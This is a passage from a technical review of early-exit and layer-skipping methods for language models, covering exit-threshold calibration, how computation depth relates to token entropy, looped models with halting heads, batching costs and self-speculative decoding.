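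Schuster and colleagues also found that an early mistake in a text does more damage than a late one, because more tokens follow it. So for some tasks they lowered the threshold as the text went on. In one setting, the threshold starts at 0.82 and falls to about 0.72 by the maximum length.

### Later work on calibration

Jazbec, Timans and colleagues (2024), in *Fast yet Safe*, wanted to calibrate with far fewer examples than the roughly 8,000 that CALM used. They assume that later exits are better on average, though not for every input. One of their methods accepts a threshold if

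$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R} + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \epsilon$$

where $\hat{R}$ is the average loss on the calibration examples, $B$ is the largest possible loss and $\epsilon$ is now the tolerated average loss. With 100 examples, a maximum loss of 1 and a tolerance of 0.05, the measured loss has to be at most 0.0405. This guarantees the limit only on average over possible calibration sets. A stricter method, which holds with high probability like CALM's, also saved more computation than CALM's procedure on the same model.

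The assumption fails when later layers can make answers worse. Wynn and colleagues found that with misleading context, the risk didn't change steadily with the threshold, so they returned to CALM's testing procedure. They also made the system ignore the user's context and answer from the question alone when no layer is confident enough.

All these guarantees assume that new prompts resemble the calibration prompts. Kaplan measured how much this matters for Qwen2.5-1.5B with an exit at layer 14 of 28. The lowest probability threshold at which 90% of early tokens were acceptable was 0.30 for arithmetic problems, 0.70 for customer-service replies, 0.89 for explanations in English and 0.98 for the same explanations in Chinese. A decoded probability of 0.8 can therefore be reliable enough in one kind of text but not in another.

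The last layer can also be poorly calibrated. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that in multilingual models, confidence scores from some middle layers match the accuracy of the final answers better than the last layer's scores do.

*Beyond Greedy Exits* (Bajpai and Hanawal, 2025) lets the threshold change during use. A small network estimates how reliable the confidence is at each exit, and the system multiplies the confidence by this estimate. It then tries different thresholds and favours those that give a high product while using few layers. The method can adapt to new kinds of text without knowing the right answers. But the reliability network learns from earlier data, so its estimates could also be wrong for unfamiliar text.

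Another problem is that the calibration judges individual tokens rather than whole answers. Arithmetic problems had the lowest safe threshold in Kaplan's test because most of the wording in a worked solution is routine. He then had three models solve 60 new problems, which all three answered correctly when they ran every layer. With exits at half depth and a threshold of 0.7, they solved only 10, 12 and 28. At 0.85 they solved 11, 34 and 40. For the model that solved 12, 87% of early tokens in arithmetic had counted as acceptable during calibration, a higher share than for any other kind of text.

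Kaplan estimates that only about five of the 200 tokens in a solution contain the answer, so errors there hardly affect the average. The measure can also accept a wrong digit at those positions, because the nucleus can contain several digits just before the model writes one. CALM's procedure allows a loss based on the final answer, which would detect these errors, but most ordinary text has no answer that a program can check.

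### Certain tokens that were not cheap

An exit rule can work very well even when some of the tokens the model ends up certain about need many layers. Suppose 1,000 tokens have a final entropy close to zero, and the model is confident about 800 of them by the middle layer but about the other 200 only near the end. A good rule exits early on the 800 and makes hardly any mistakes, even though the other 200 need almost every layer. The product "391" could easily be among the 200.

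The rule can separate the two groups because it uses intermediate entropy, which is still high for the 200 tokens at the middle layer. Final entropy is low for all 1,000, so it can't show whether a given token could have stopped early.

An exit system can also run more layers than a token needs. After "My neighbour's name is", no name becomes much more probable than the others at any layer, so a confidence rule runs all the layers even though the prediction is easy.

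## Whether depth follows entropy

A confidence rule ties depth to entropy by design, so its exits can't show whether uncertain tokens need more layers. To test that, researchers must measure depth without using entropy and then compare the two. Zheng and colleagues did this with AVERT, whose routers receive only a token's hidden state and the budget for the response.

### Executed depth under a budget

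Zheng and colleagues let the model write responses with layer skipping. They then ran the same text through it with every layer on and computed the final entropy of each prediction, so skipping can't inflate the entropy. This pairs the number of layers run at "Barack" with the uncertainty about what follows "Barack". At each budget, they sorted the positions into four equal groups by entropy. The model ran more layers on average for the more uncertain groups. They plot the gaps between the groups and the rank correlations but state only the direction in the text. Group averages can rise steadily even if the correlation across individual tokens is weak.

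The routers could still respond to uncertainty without receiving entropy as an input, since Ahdritz and colleagues found that hidden states carry information about it. Whether they should respond to it depends on the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{lm}} + \lambda\,\lvert \bar{a} - \Omega \rvert$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{lm}}$ is the ordinary prediction loss, $\bar{a}$ is the average share of layers that a response's tokens run, and $\Omega$ is the budget. The weight $\lambda$ is 10. When Zheng and colleagues set it to 0, the routers ran at least 99.6% of the layers at every budget they tested, so the routers skip layers only because of the penalty.

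Since the penalty depends only on the average, moving a layer from one token to another within a response costs nothing. Training favours the move if it lowers the loss at one token by more than it raises it at the other. What matters is how much a token's loss falls with extra layers, not how high it is at the end. Some made-up losses in bits show the difference:

| Next token | Loss with few layers | Loss with all layers | Gain |
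|---|---|---|---|
| "Obama" after "Barack" | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| "391" after "17 × 23 =" | 9.8 | 0.1 | 9.7 |
| A neighbour's first name | 5.3 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| A noun after "The committee rejected the" | 7.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

An ideal router would give the most layers to "391", although its final entropy is as low as that of "Obama". But loss can't fall below zero, so a token whose loss starts at 0.3 bits can improve by at most 0.3 bits. If most near-certain tokens in a text are like "Obama", and many uncertain ones are like the noun, executed depth will rise with entropy on average. Zheng and colleagues trained and tested on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers that probably contains few calculations.

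Allocating depth unevenly across tokens does improve the responses. In a second version, Zheng and colleagues penalised each token separately for departing from the budget, which pushed all tokens towards the same depth. The average depth hardly changed, but the responses scored lower at 12 of the 13 budgets and the same at the other.

Arithmetic suffered most from a tighter budget. Over five training runs of LLaMA-3.1-8B, cutting the budget from 100% to 70% lowered the average score for general responses from 3.64 to 3.39 on a five-point scale, and accuracy on GSM8K from 42.4% to 21.8%. The routers may have given calculated tokens too few layers, as would be expected if training on Alpaca had led them to treat such tokens as easy. However, one wrong number is more likely to ruin a solution than one poor word is to ruin a general answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the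 routers' choices.

### Loss and the benefit of depth in looped models

Looped language models provide a more direct test. They apply the same block of layers to a token several times, in passes called iterations. Because the models are trained with different numbers of iterations, researchers can stop processing a token at any of these points and measure how much its prediction would have improved with more iterations.

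Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, trained such models with up to eight iterations. A small extra layer, the halting head, reads the hidden state after each iteration and gives the probability of stopping there. In the version that worked best, training minimises

$$\sum_t p_t L_t + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p_G)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of stopping at iteration $t$ and $L_t$ is the prediction loss there. The second term pulls $p$ towards a fixed distribution $p_G$ that favours early stops. If the head could choose $p$ freely for every token, the best choice would be

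$$p_t \propto p_G(t)\, e^{-L_t/\beta}$$

Adding the same amount to every $L_t$ leaves this unchanged, so a first name with a loss of 5 bits at every iteration should stop as early as an "Obama" with a loss of 0.1 bits at every iteration. In these models, both should stop at iteration 2, because the exit rule stops a token once its cumulative stopping probability reaches 30%, and $p_G$ assigns 28% to the first iteration and 21% to the second.

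Wu and colleagues then sorted the tokens into fifths by their loss after all eight iterations. The gain below is the drop in loss from the first iteration to the eighth, in nats.

| Final loss | Iterations run (140M model) | Gain | Iterations run (770M model) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 2.28 | 0.06 | 2.03 | 0.01 |
| Second | 3.08 | 0.29 | 2.54 | 0.12 |
| Third | 3.33 | 0.34 | 2.98 | 0.26 |
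| Fourth | 3.40 | 0.24 | 3.06 | 0.21 |
| Highest fifth | 3.48 | 0.12 | 3.16 | 0.09 |

The easiest tokens gained almost nothing from depth and stopped near iteration 2, as the formula predicts. But the hardest tokens ran the most iterations, even though tokens in the middle fifth of difficulty gained about three times as much. Across individual tokens in the three models tested, the number of iterations had a rank correlation of 0.48 to 0.56 with final loss but only 0.21 to 0.23 with the gain from depth. So the head followed difficulty more closely than the benefit of more computation.

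The contrast is probably somewhat exaggerated. Final loss is the surprisal of the token that came next, which isn't available to the head when it predicts. Suppose the later iterations rightly raise the probability of "Obama" from 0.90 to 0.97, but this text continues with "and". The loss at that position is high and has grown with depth. Sorting by final loss puts such cases in the highest fifth, which lowers the average gain there, and it has the opposite effect in the lowest fifth. The gain is also a difference between two noisy numbers, which weakens its correlation with other quantities. Sorting by final entropy would avoid much of the problem, because entropy doesn't depend on which token came next.

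The halting head's choices were still useful. When Wu and colleagues kept the iteration counts but assigned them to tokens at random, the smallest model's loss rose from 1.220 to 1.229 bits per byte. This increase is about two-fifths of the model's advantage over one without a halting head at the same average depth.

### Stopping when the output stops changing

A looped model can also stop iterating on a token without estimating its difficulty. In *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, the model stops once an iteration barely changes the token's output distribution. This can happen whether the distribution is flat or peaked, so depth under this rule has no built-in link to certainty.

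In a small model trained on educational web pages, numerals stopped after 3.81 iterations on average and words after 4.25. In an even smaller model trained on simple children's stories, numerals used the most iterations of any token type. The paper's explanation is that the stories contain simple recurring arithmetic, where extra iterations help, whereas many numerals on web pages are isolated and the model can't resolve them further. For example, the model would stay uncertain about a house number in an address however many iterations it ran. The paper doesn't report entropy for each token type, so it doesn't show whether the numerals that stopped early were the uncertain ones.

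The same paper compares this rule with a router trained on the model's own behaviour to decide when to stop. At an average of three iterations, the loss was 3.231 with the convergence rule, 3.272 with three iterations for every token, and 3.385 with the router. A router can therefore do worse than a fixed depth, so how many iterations a token gets may not reliably show how many it needs.

Some variable-depth designs can't show whether depth follows entropy. Mixture-of-Recursions, a looped design from 2025, admits a fixed share of the tokens to each further iteration, so a token's depth depends on how it ranks against the others. In TaH-3, training assigns each token a depth according to a second model's loss. *Closing the Loop* (2026) criticises this depth as a proxy for difficulty, since it isn't defined as the first iteration at which the model predicts the token correctly. A correlation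 between depth and uncertainty in TaH-3 would largely reflect the rule that assigned the depths.

### Certain tokens that settle late

The evidence so far suggests that near-certain tokens usually use fewer layers, but the exceptions matter for early exit. Chen and colleagues plotted how each token of an answer by GPT-OSS-120B settled over the model's 36 layers. Words such as "and" and "is" settled early, as did "boxed", which is part of the standard formatting for a final answer. The likely exceptions, which settled late, were the tokens after "+" and "=" and the answers "13" and "(D)".

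Chen and colleagues don't report the final entropy of these tokens. A result after an equals sign probably has low entropy if the preceding steps determine it, but the model may have given another option nearly the same probability as "(D)". Results from other models are mixed. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) finds that low-entropy tokens in mathematical reasoning often carry out a step that is already determined, but *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) finds many symbols and parts of formulas among the high-entropy tokens. The settling measure tends to make tokens with a peaked final distribution look deep, which is weak evidence that the tokens in Chen and colleagues' study had low entropy.

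A counting argument shows that late-settling certain tokens are probably common. If a share $a$ of the tokens is nearly certain and a share $b$ settles late, the share that does both is at least

$$a + b - 1$$

Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, used the plain logit lens to find each token's saturation layer in six models. In five of them, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, more than half of the tokens settled in the last quarter of the layers. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) measured the final entropy of 45.9 million tokens from that model and two larger versions of it. The 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy. If both shares held in the same text, at least 10% of the tokens would be nearly certain and still settle late,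 or at least 30% if the two properties were independent.

The same calculation gives a higher minimum for Qwen3-8B. Wang and colleagues found that 80% of its tokens in mathematical reasoning had an entropy below 0.672, and Hu found that more than half of its tokens settled late, so at least 30% would be low-entropy tokens that settled late. But Hu's prompts were about metallic glasses, machine learning and films, and the shares could differ in mathematics.

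Near ties can't explain why some tokens that end up nearly certain settle late, but faults in the plain logit lens might. Repeating Hu's measurements with a tuned lens would show how much of the late settling remains.

Hu also measured entropy at intermediate layers, using only the 256 most probable tokens, which caps the value at 8 bits and understates the entropy of very flat distributions. Entropy rose in the early layers, then fell sharply around the middle of the model, before the top token stopped changing. Low intermediate entropy therefore often comes before the final choice. *LoopCD* (2026) describes something similar in looped models, which assign high confidence too early for a minority of tokens and later revise those predictions.

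### Late settling, confidence and accuracy

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the share of tokens that settled late in whole answers correlated with accuracy. For each of 32 combinations of model and benchmark, they sampled 25 answers per question, sorted them into five groups by this share, and correlated it with accuracy across the groups. The correlation was positive in 30 of the 32 cases and averaged 0.687. When they repeated the procedure with negative entropy, which is high when the model is confident, the average correlation was 0.571.

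This is hard to reconcile with the idea that certainty and shallowness are the same thing. If they were, more confident answers would contain fewer late-settling tokens, so the two measures should usually have opposite correlations with accuracy.

It isn't a contradiction, though. Two quantities can both correlate positively with a third and negatively with each other. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are their correlations with accuracy, measured on the same data, their correlation with each other must lie between

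$$r_1 r_2 \pm \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

With 0.687 and 0.571, the range is −0.20 to 0.99. This range is only approximate, because Chen and colleagues formed separate groups for each measure and the two figures are averages over many cases.

Grouping also makes relationships look stronger. If accuracy in the five groups were 50%, 51%, 52%, 53% and 54%, and the late share rose in equal steps, the correlation would be 1 across the groups but about 0.03 across individual answers. With five points, a single correlation has to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The consistent sign across models and benchmarks is better evidence than the size of the average correlation.

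More importantly, a correlation between answers doesn't show which tokens within an answer settle late. Even if uncertain tokens settled late and certain ones early in every answer, correct answers could still have a higher share of late-settling tokens and a lower average entropy. This could happen if wrong answers contained a few extremely uncertain tokens among much routine text. Length alone can produce such a difference. In a pair of answers that Chen and colleagues print, 19.0% of the correct answer's 3,725 tokens settled late, compared with 13.9% of the wrong answer's 27,724. The wrong answer still has more than five times as many late-settling tokens, about 3,850 against 710.

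The relationship reverses when the model's reasoning setting changes. At a higher setting, GPT-OSS-120B wrote longer, more accurate answers, but a smaller share of its tokens settled late. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model spreads its computation over more tokens instead of more layers. The measure is also biased towards peaked distributions, so a more confident answer can have a higher share of late tokens without any additional computation.

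### What else could link depth and entropy

Token frequency is the most obvious alternative explanation, since frequent tokens are often both easy to predict and the default guess in early layers. In Wu and colleagues' smallest model, rare tokens took an average of 3.34 iterations and frequent ones 3.08, compared with 2.97 and 2.68 in the largest model with this kind of head. These differences are smaller than the difference between the easiest and hardest fifths, so frequency is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

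Copying lowers both entropy and depth. In Chen and colleagues' example, "13" became readable in earlier layers after its first appearance in the answer. The token and its overall frequency were the same each time, but the model could now copy it. The model may also have been more certain by then, so the example doesn't separate the effect of copying from that of entropy. Hu's data may have the same problem on a larger scale. Llama 3.1 8B had the smallest share of late-settling tokens, 33%, but in one run of 2,048 tokens it got stuck in a loop and used only 45 different ones. A version trained further on another model's reasoning used 311 different tokens in the same test, and more than half of its tokens settled late. Repetition could explain some of the difference in depth between the two.

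Token position could matter too, because the model has more text to predict from later in a response, which may lower entropy. Under a compute budget, it may also help to run more layers on early tokens, since more tokens will attend to their cache entries. Together, these tendencies would make entropy and depth correlate even if uncertainty had no effect on depth. When depth is measured by the saturation layer, near ties between top predictions add another link between entropy and measured depth.

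### A comparison at equal entropy

A controlled test would hold final entropy constant and vary how the model obtains the token. Ideally, the token itself would also be the same:

| Source of the token | Prompt | Next token |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised | "He never flies on Friday the" | "13" |
| Copied | "The code is 13. I repeat, the code is" | "13" |
| Calculated | "481 ÷ 37 =" | "13" |

Researchers would collect many such sets and keep those in which the model's final entropy is nearly equal across the three prompts, say within 0.02 bits. They would also match the gap between the top two logits and add neutral text to the shorter prompts so the token comes at the same position in all three. Using the same token removes differences in frequency and tokenization.

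If depth depends only on entropy, copied, memorised and calculated tokens with equal entropy should have the same average depth. If it depends on computation, the calculated tokens should be deeper, and copied and memorised tokens might also differ from each other. Researchers could use a tuned lens to measure the layer at which each prediction settles, and routers to measure how many layers the model runs. They could then stop the model at each layer to check whether the rest of the text changes.

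The test would need only about 63 tokens of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of two layers. This assumes a standard deviation of 4 layers, which is within the range for FlexiDepth's tasks.

A companion test would vary the entropy while keeping the computation roughly constant. The prompt could list one, two, four or eight names, each beginning with a different token, and ask for one of them at random. If the model chose evenly, the entropy of the first token would be 0, 1, 2 or 3 bits, but the computation would still be close to copying a name from a list. Executed depth would be the best measure here, because an even choice creates near ties and a flat final distribution, which bias the two lens measures in opposite directions.

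Selecting for low entropy could still make the calculated group resemble the first group in the table, because the divisions that a model answers with near certainty in a single pass may be the ones it has memorised. Researchers could reduce this risk by using larger numbers that are unlikely to occur together in the training data, or operations defined only in the prompt. If the model was never certain of such answers within its fixed number of layers, they would need a stronger model or an easier operation.

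## How much computation early exit saves

Even if a system could identify every easy token, the savings would depend on how common those tokens are and how early they can stop. Suppose a share $q$ of the tokens exits after a fraction $d$ of the layers, and the others run every layer. Relative to the full model, the layers then cost

$$qd + (1-q) = 1 - q(1-d)$$

and the speed-up is at most the reciprocal. If half the tokens exit halfway, the cost is 75% and the speed-up 1.33. Liu, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX*, use the same formula. In their example, 90% of the tokens exit after a quarter of the layers, which makes generation 3.1 times as fast. If only 30% of the tokens can exit, the speed-up can't exceed 1.43, even if those tokens cost nothing.

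The exit test adds computation. A token that exits needs one multiplication by the output matrix, as it would without early exit, but a token that fails the test needs two. Based on the computation Kaplan reports for this multiplication, exiting at half depth saves computation only if more than 43% of tokens exit in the small Qwen2.5-0.5B, or more than 15% in a 7-billion-parameter model.

Kaplan also timed the larger model on a laptop and measured a speed-up of 1.35 with 60% of tokens exiting halfway. The formula gives 1.43 for this case, and Kaplan estimated 1.38. He appears to have counted only one multiplication per token, and counting the second would lower his estimate to 1.33. The laptop test doesn't show whether 1.38 or 1.33 is more accurate, because he fixed the exit rate in advance instead of computing each token's confidence.

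Estimates of the most computation early exit could save vary widely. *LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava et al., 2024) applied the output matrix after every layer while Llama 1 7B completed a Python function. A token needed 23.45 of the 32 layers on average, so even a perfect exit rule that required no computation itself would have saved only about a quarter of the computation. The word "for" at the start of a loop needed all 32 layers, though a programmer would find it easy to predict. *River-LLM* (Shen and Zou, 2026) calculated a much higher limit for Llama 3.2 1B on school mathematics, a 3.3-fold speed-up with a 6% drop in accuracy. That model had exit layers prepared for the purpose, while the Llama 1 figure comes from a single prompt and an output matrix trained to decode only the last layer.

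### Early exit in newer models

Most early-exit systems use models from 2023 or earlier. In March 2026, Wei and colleagues tested whether newer models have as many layers to spare. For an exit after layer $\ell$ of $L$, they combine the share of layers skipped with the similarity of the outputs:

$$A_\ell = \tilde{S}_\ell^{\,\alpha}\, w_\ell^{\,1-\alpha}, \qquad w_\ell = \frac{L-\ell}{L}$$

Here $\tilde{S}_\ell$ is the cosine similarity between the logits decoded at layer $\ell$ and the final logits, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The parameter $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the two parts. A model's score is the average of $A_\ell$ over all layers before the last.

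The scores fall in a narrow range, so a small difference in score can reflect a large difference in similarity. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a model would score about 0.67 if its intermediate logits pointed in exactly the same direction as the final ones, and 0.47 if their cosine similarity were 0 at every layer.

Wei and colleagues also measured how many layers a model could skip if the exit rule had access to the final logits. The model stopped at the first layer whose logits were similar enough to the final ones. They chose the similarity threshold to skip as many layers as possible while losing at most five points of accuracy.

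| Model | Score | Layers skipped on MMLU | Layers skipped on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.46 | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.47 | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.36 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.51 | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.59 | 7.26% | 4.48% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that newer generations of models suit early exit less well. The Llama results fit this conclusion, but Qwen's score rose from 0.36 to 0.51 between its second and third generations, and GPT-OSS-20B, one of the newest models compared, has the highest score. The score is also only a rough guide to the savings, since Qwen3-8B scores almost the same as Llama 2 7B but could skip far fewer layers.

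One proposed explanation is that better training leaves less redundancy between layers. In Pythia-12B, similarity to the final output rose almost linearly with depth early in training, but by the end of training it stayed low through the middle layers and rose mostly near the last one. Instruction tuning, which trains a finished model to follow requests, delayed the rise further in Qwen3-4B. Larger models usually scored higher, perhaps because they have more layers than most tokens need.

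Architecture seems to matter too. Of three models, the dense Qwen3-8B, in which every token uses all the weights of a layer, suited early exit best. A mixture-of-experts model from the same family came second, and a state-space model, which carries information forward in a running state instead of attending to earlier tokens, came last. Wei and colleagues suggest that the final token is determined in deeper layers in mixture-of-experts models, and that each layer of a state-space model depends closely on the others. But this comparison includes only one model of each kind, and GPT-OSS-20B is itself a mixture of experts.

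The very low skip rates apply to models without trained exits. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, Kaplan found that the plain output matrix produced an acceptable token from the middle layer at most 1.4% of the time, while a trained lens did so 61–78% of the time. The middle layer therefore held the information in a form that the output matrix could not decode. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that extra training can help. Elhoushi and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3 8B for early exit, and it scored 0.54, compared with 0.46 without that training.

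### A threshold for each deployment

Savings also depend on the text. Kaplan used his calibration of Qwen2.5-1.5B, with its exit at half depth, to compare a single threshold for all uses with a separate threshold for each.

| Kind of text | Tokens exiting, shared threshold | Tokens exiting, own threshold | Layers saved, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems | 50.4% | 96.4% | 48% |
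| Extracting facts into a list | 30.0% | 66.9% | 33% |
| Customer-service replies | 21.8% | 56.8% | 28% |
| Python functions | 18.2% | 29.3% | 15% |
| Explanations in English | 9.1% | 21.8% | 11% |
| Explanations in Chinese | 7.6% | 7.6% | 4% |

The shared threshold had to be safe for Chinese, the hardest kind of text, so every other kind ran more layers than it needed. Training a separate lens for each kind of text added only about two percentage points to the share of acceptable tokens.

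Early exit saves little or no computation on ordinary explanations. The output matrix takes as much computation as five layers in this model, so an exit at half depth saves computation only if more than 26% of tokens use it. By that count, early exit would slow down the explanations in both languages. The 96.4% figure for arithmetic isn't a usable saving either, because the models got most of their answers wrong even at much stricter thresholds than the one that produced it.

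### Choosing layers for each token or each response

All these systems assume that choosing the depth separately for each token is worthwhile. Glavas, Chataoui and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic layer selection in decoder-only transformers*, tested this assumption on OPT-1.3B, a 24-layer model. They trained a small router at each layer. In one version the routers received the token's hidden state, and in the other they received a constant input, so they could learn only how often to skip each layer. The routers that received the hidden state did not perform significantly better.

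They then tried choosing the depth once for each response. They generated answers with the full model and with versions that ran 12, 8 or 4 evenly spaced layers, and an oracle picked one of the four answers to each prompt. The oracle's picks matched the full model's average score while using an average of 5.6 layers, or 23.3% of the full model's layers. The oracle picked the four-layer version's answer for 69.6% of prompts, although that version scored only 0.249 when used for every prompt, compared with 0.342 for the full model.

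The oracle has an unfair advantage because it picks after comparing the answers with a reference text. Suppose two systems each score 0.2 or 0.4 at random, so both average 0.3. An oracle that always picks the better answer averages 0.35, even though no prompt suits one system more than the other. Luck of this kind probably explains part of the result. Even when the compute budget allowed all 24 layers for every prompt, the oracle picked a smaller version for more than 68% of them. A real system would have to predict the best version from the prompt alone.

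Shen and Zou reach the opposite conclusion about choosing one exit layer per response. If all tokens must exit at the same layer and the text must stay the same, the token that needs the most layers sets the depth for the whole response. In a response of 100 tokens, at least one is likely to need nearly every layer. The two results are compatible because the oracle of Glavas and colleagues accepts a different text if it scores as well.

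The negative result for single tokens may be due to weak routers. Each was a single linear layer, and FlexiDepth also did badly on school mathematics when Luo and colleagues gave it a linear router. AVERT uses nonlinear routers. Zheng and colleagues compared it with other layer-skipping systems across three models, six measures and 13 budgets, and it was best or tied for best in 206 of 234 comparisons. At a 40% budget on LLaMA-3.1-8B, its general responses scored 2.02 out of 5, compared with 1.48 for a system that runs the same number of layers for every token.

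Basing the number of layers on the token also worked better in Kaplan's experiments. When Qwen2.5-0.5B ran all its layers on a fixed schedule, such as every second token, its text had a perplexity of 14.4 with half the full computation. With the same amount of computation, choosing those tokens by confidence gave a perplexity of 3.2. The full model's perplexity was 1.70.

Good routing still can't make up for too few layers. AVERT scored 2.02, far below the 3.65 it reached at full budget, and its GSM8K accuracy fell from 42.5% to 2.0%.

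### Filling the gaps in the cache

The gaps that an easy token leaves in the KV cache can harm the harder tokens that follow. Shen and Zou compare four ways of dealing with them:

- The system can save the hidden state at the exit and run the skipped layers when a later token needs them. In a long text, this cancels most of the savings.
- It can forbid any token to run deeper than the tokens before it. This leaves no gaps, but a calculation near the end of a response can't get the layers it needs.
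- It can compute the missing entries from the exit layer's hidden state, as CALM does. They are only approximate, and computing them takes time.
- It can hide the token from attention at the skipped layers. In their tests, the model then had to run more layers to reach the same accuracy.

River-LLM sends an exiting token through a compressed copy of the remaining layers, which stores each weight in 4 bits and runs 2.4 times as fast. The copy's keys and values closely resemble the originals, with an average cosine similarity above 0.97. Generation was 1.53 to 2.16 times as fast on mathematics and code. However, the token still passes through a compressed version of every remaining layer, and compressing the whole model would also speed it up, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to easy tokens.

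*SPAR-K* (Huang, Chiang and Lee, 2026) describes a system for models that generate speech. Some tokens exit at a fixed layer, then go through the remaining layers later, together with the next token that runs at full depth. This saves no arithmetic in those layers, but it saves time because the system reads each layer's weights from memory once for several tokens. Reading weights takes longer than the arithmetic when a model serves few users. The system reduced the average depth at which the model produced speech tokens by only 5–11%.

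### Losses on factual questions

Skipping layers can also make a model worse at recalling facts, even when its summaries score well. In *FFN-SkipLLM*, Jaiswal, Hu and colleagues (2024) asked models factual questions while skipping about 20% of the layers. Accuracy fell from 79.0% to 73.3% with SkipDecode and to 70.5% with ShortGPT, two methods for skipping layers. In one example with about 25% of the layers skipped, a model using SkipDecode answered that India has no prime minister.

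Some researchers attribute the loss of accuracy from early exit to the cache, in particular to copying hidden states to skipped layers. They instead skip only feed-forward networks and run attention in every layer, so the cache has no gaps. Accuracy was then 78.9%, almost the same as the full model's.

But the two failing systems, SkipDecode and ShortGPT, don't depend on copied states, because SkipDecode never lets a later token run deeper than an earlier one and ShortGPT removes the same layers for every token. Their losses must therefore come largely from the missing layers. The comparison also favours skipping only feed-forward networks. These networks hold about two-thirds of a layer's weights, so skipping 20% of them removes only about 13% of the computation that uses weights.

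### Batches of requests

A server usually generates text for many users at once, because reading the weights takes most of the time and the server can read them once for the whole batch. Liu and colleagues measured 25.4 milliseconds per step for 16 requests to Llama 2 70B and 28.1 milliseconds for 47 requests. If even one token in the batch continues past the exit, the server has to read the deeper layers' weights anyway. If each token exits independently with probability $p$, all $N$ tokens exit together with probability $p^N$. For $p = 0.9$, they all exit together in 19% of steps with 16 requests and in 0.1% with 64.

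Making a whole batch exit when most of its tokens meet the exit rule lowers accuracy, because the other tokens exit before going through the layers they need. In a version of Llama 2 13B trained for early exit, accuracy on GSM8K was 21.6% when each request followed its own exit rule and 3.2% when the batch followed the majority. When the batch exited only if every token met the exit rule, 0.5% of tokens exited early.

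DREX, the system Liu and colleagues built, holds tokens that don't exit early at the exit layer until it has collected them from several steps, then runs the deeper layers on them together. When 90% of tokens were artificially made to exit a quarter of the way through the layers, Llama 2 70B ran 2.2 times as fast, compared with the 3.1 times predicted by the simple formula. With real exits, models generated summaries 1.58 to 1.91 times as fast, and their scores on ROUGE-2, a measure similar to ROUGE-L, fell by at most 1.4 points. On GSM8K, real exits lowered accuracy by up to 33 points. Liu and colleagues name today's early-exit models as the main limitation.

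Layer skipping has the same problem. FlexiDepth skips 8 of 32 layers on average, so it should run 1.33 times as fast as the original model. Da, Ferhatosmanoglu and Kalyvianaki (2026) found in *vSkipper* that FlexiDepth generated text 21.0% more slowly than the original model for one request and 14.6% more slowly for eight. They built a server that groups tokens by whether they run a layer, writes keys and values for those that skip it, and turns skipping off when it wouldn't save time.

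Near the server's maximum load, this cut the average time per request by 36.8% on GSM8K and 13.6% on BBH. Much of the time saved was probably time spent waiting in a queue, which shrinks quickly when a nearly full server gets slightly faster. At a lighter load, the reductions were 6.6% and 4.6%. When requests arrived faster than the server could handle them, it completed 11.3% more of them on GSM8K and 7.4% more on BBH.

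### Drafting with the early layers

Self-speculative decoding uses predictable tokens without relying on an exit rule to be right. In LayerSkip, it works as follows:

1. The early layers generate a few tokens, one after another, as a draft.
2. The remaining layers process all the drafted tokens in parallel, starting from the hidden states and cache entries that the early layers have already computed.
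3. The system keeps the draft up to the first token that differs from the full model's choice.
4. It replaces that token with the full model's choice, discards the rest of the draft and starts again.

When the early layers draft tokens and the full model checks them, greedy decoding produces the same text as the full model alone, apart from rounding errors. After "New", the early layers might draft "York City", which the full model would accept. If they drafted "381" as the product of 17 and 23, the full model could replace it with "391", so the mistake would add time without reducing accuracy. Every token that stays in the text has passed through all the layers, so the key-value cache has no missing entries.

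Suppose the system drafts $n$ tokens with a fraction $d$ of the layers, and the full model accepts each with probability $a$, independently of the others. If checking the whole draft takes as long as generating one token normally, the speed-up is

$$\frac{1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^n}{1 + nd}$$

If a model drafts four tokens at a time with a quarter of its layers, then checks them with the full model, an acceptance rate of 80% gives a theoretical speedup of 1.68 times. If 80% of tokens instead exited at that layer without being checked, the model would use 40% of its layers per token on average, for a theoretical speedup of 2.5 times, but the full model would not correct mistakes in the early outputs.

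Ordinary models draft poorly from their intermediate layers because those layers were not trained to feed the output matrix. *LayerSkip* therefore adds a prediction loss at intermediate layers and randomly drops layers during training, dropping later layers more often. Elhoushi and colleagues report speed-ups of 1.34 to 2.16 times, depending on the task. *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) notes that looped models don't need such training to draft with a few iterations and check with the rest.

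This method saves time but not arithmetic, because every accepted token still runs through all the layers and the work on rejected tokens is wasted. The time saving comes from reading the weights only once to check several tokens. That advantage shrinks when a server already shares each reading among many users. Liu and colleagues measured this with EAGLE-3, which drafts with a small added network instead of the early layers. On Llama 3.1 8B, its speed-up fell from 1.25 times with 16 requests at once to 0.99 times with as many as fit in memory. Over the same range, DREX's speed-up with artificial exits rose from 1.18 to 1.79 times, because skipping layers also saves arithmetic.
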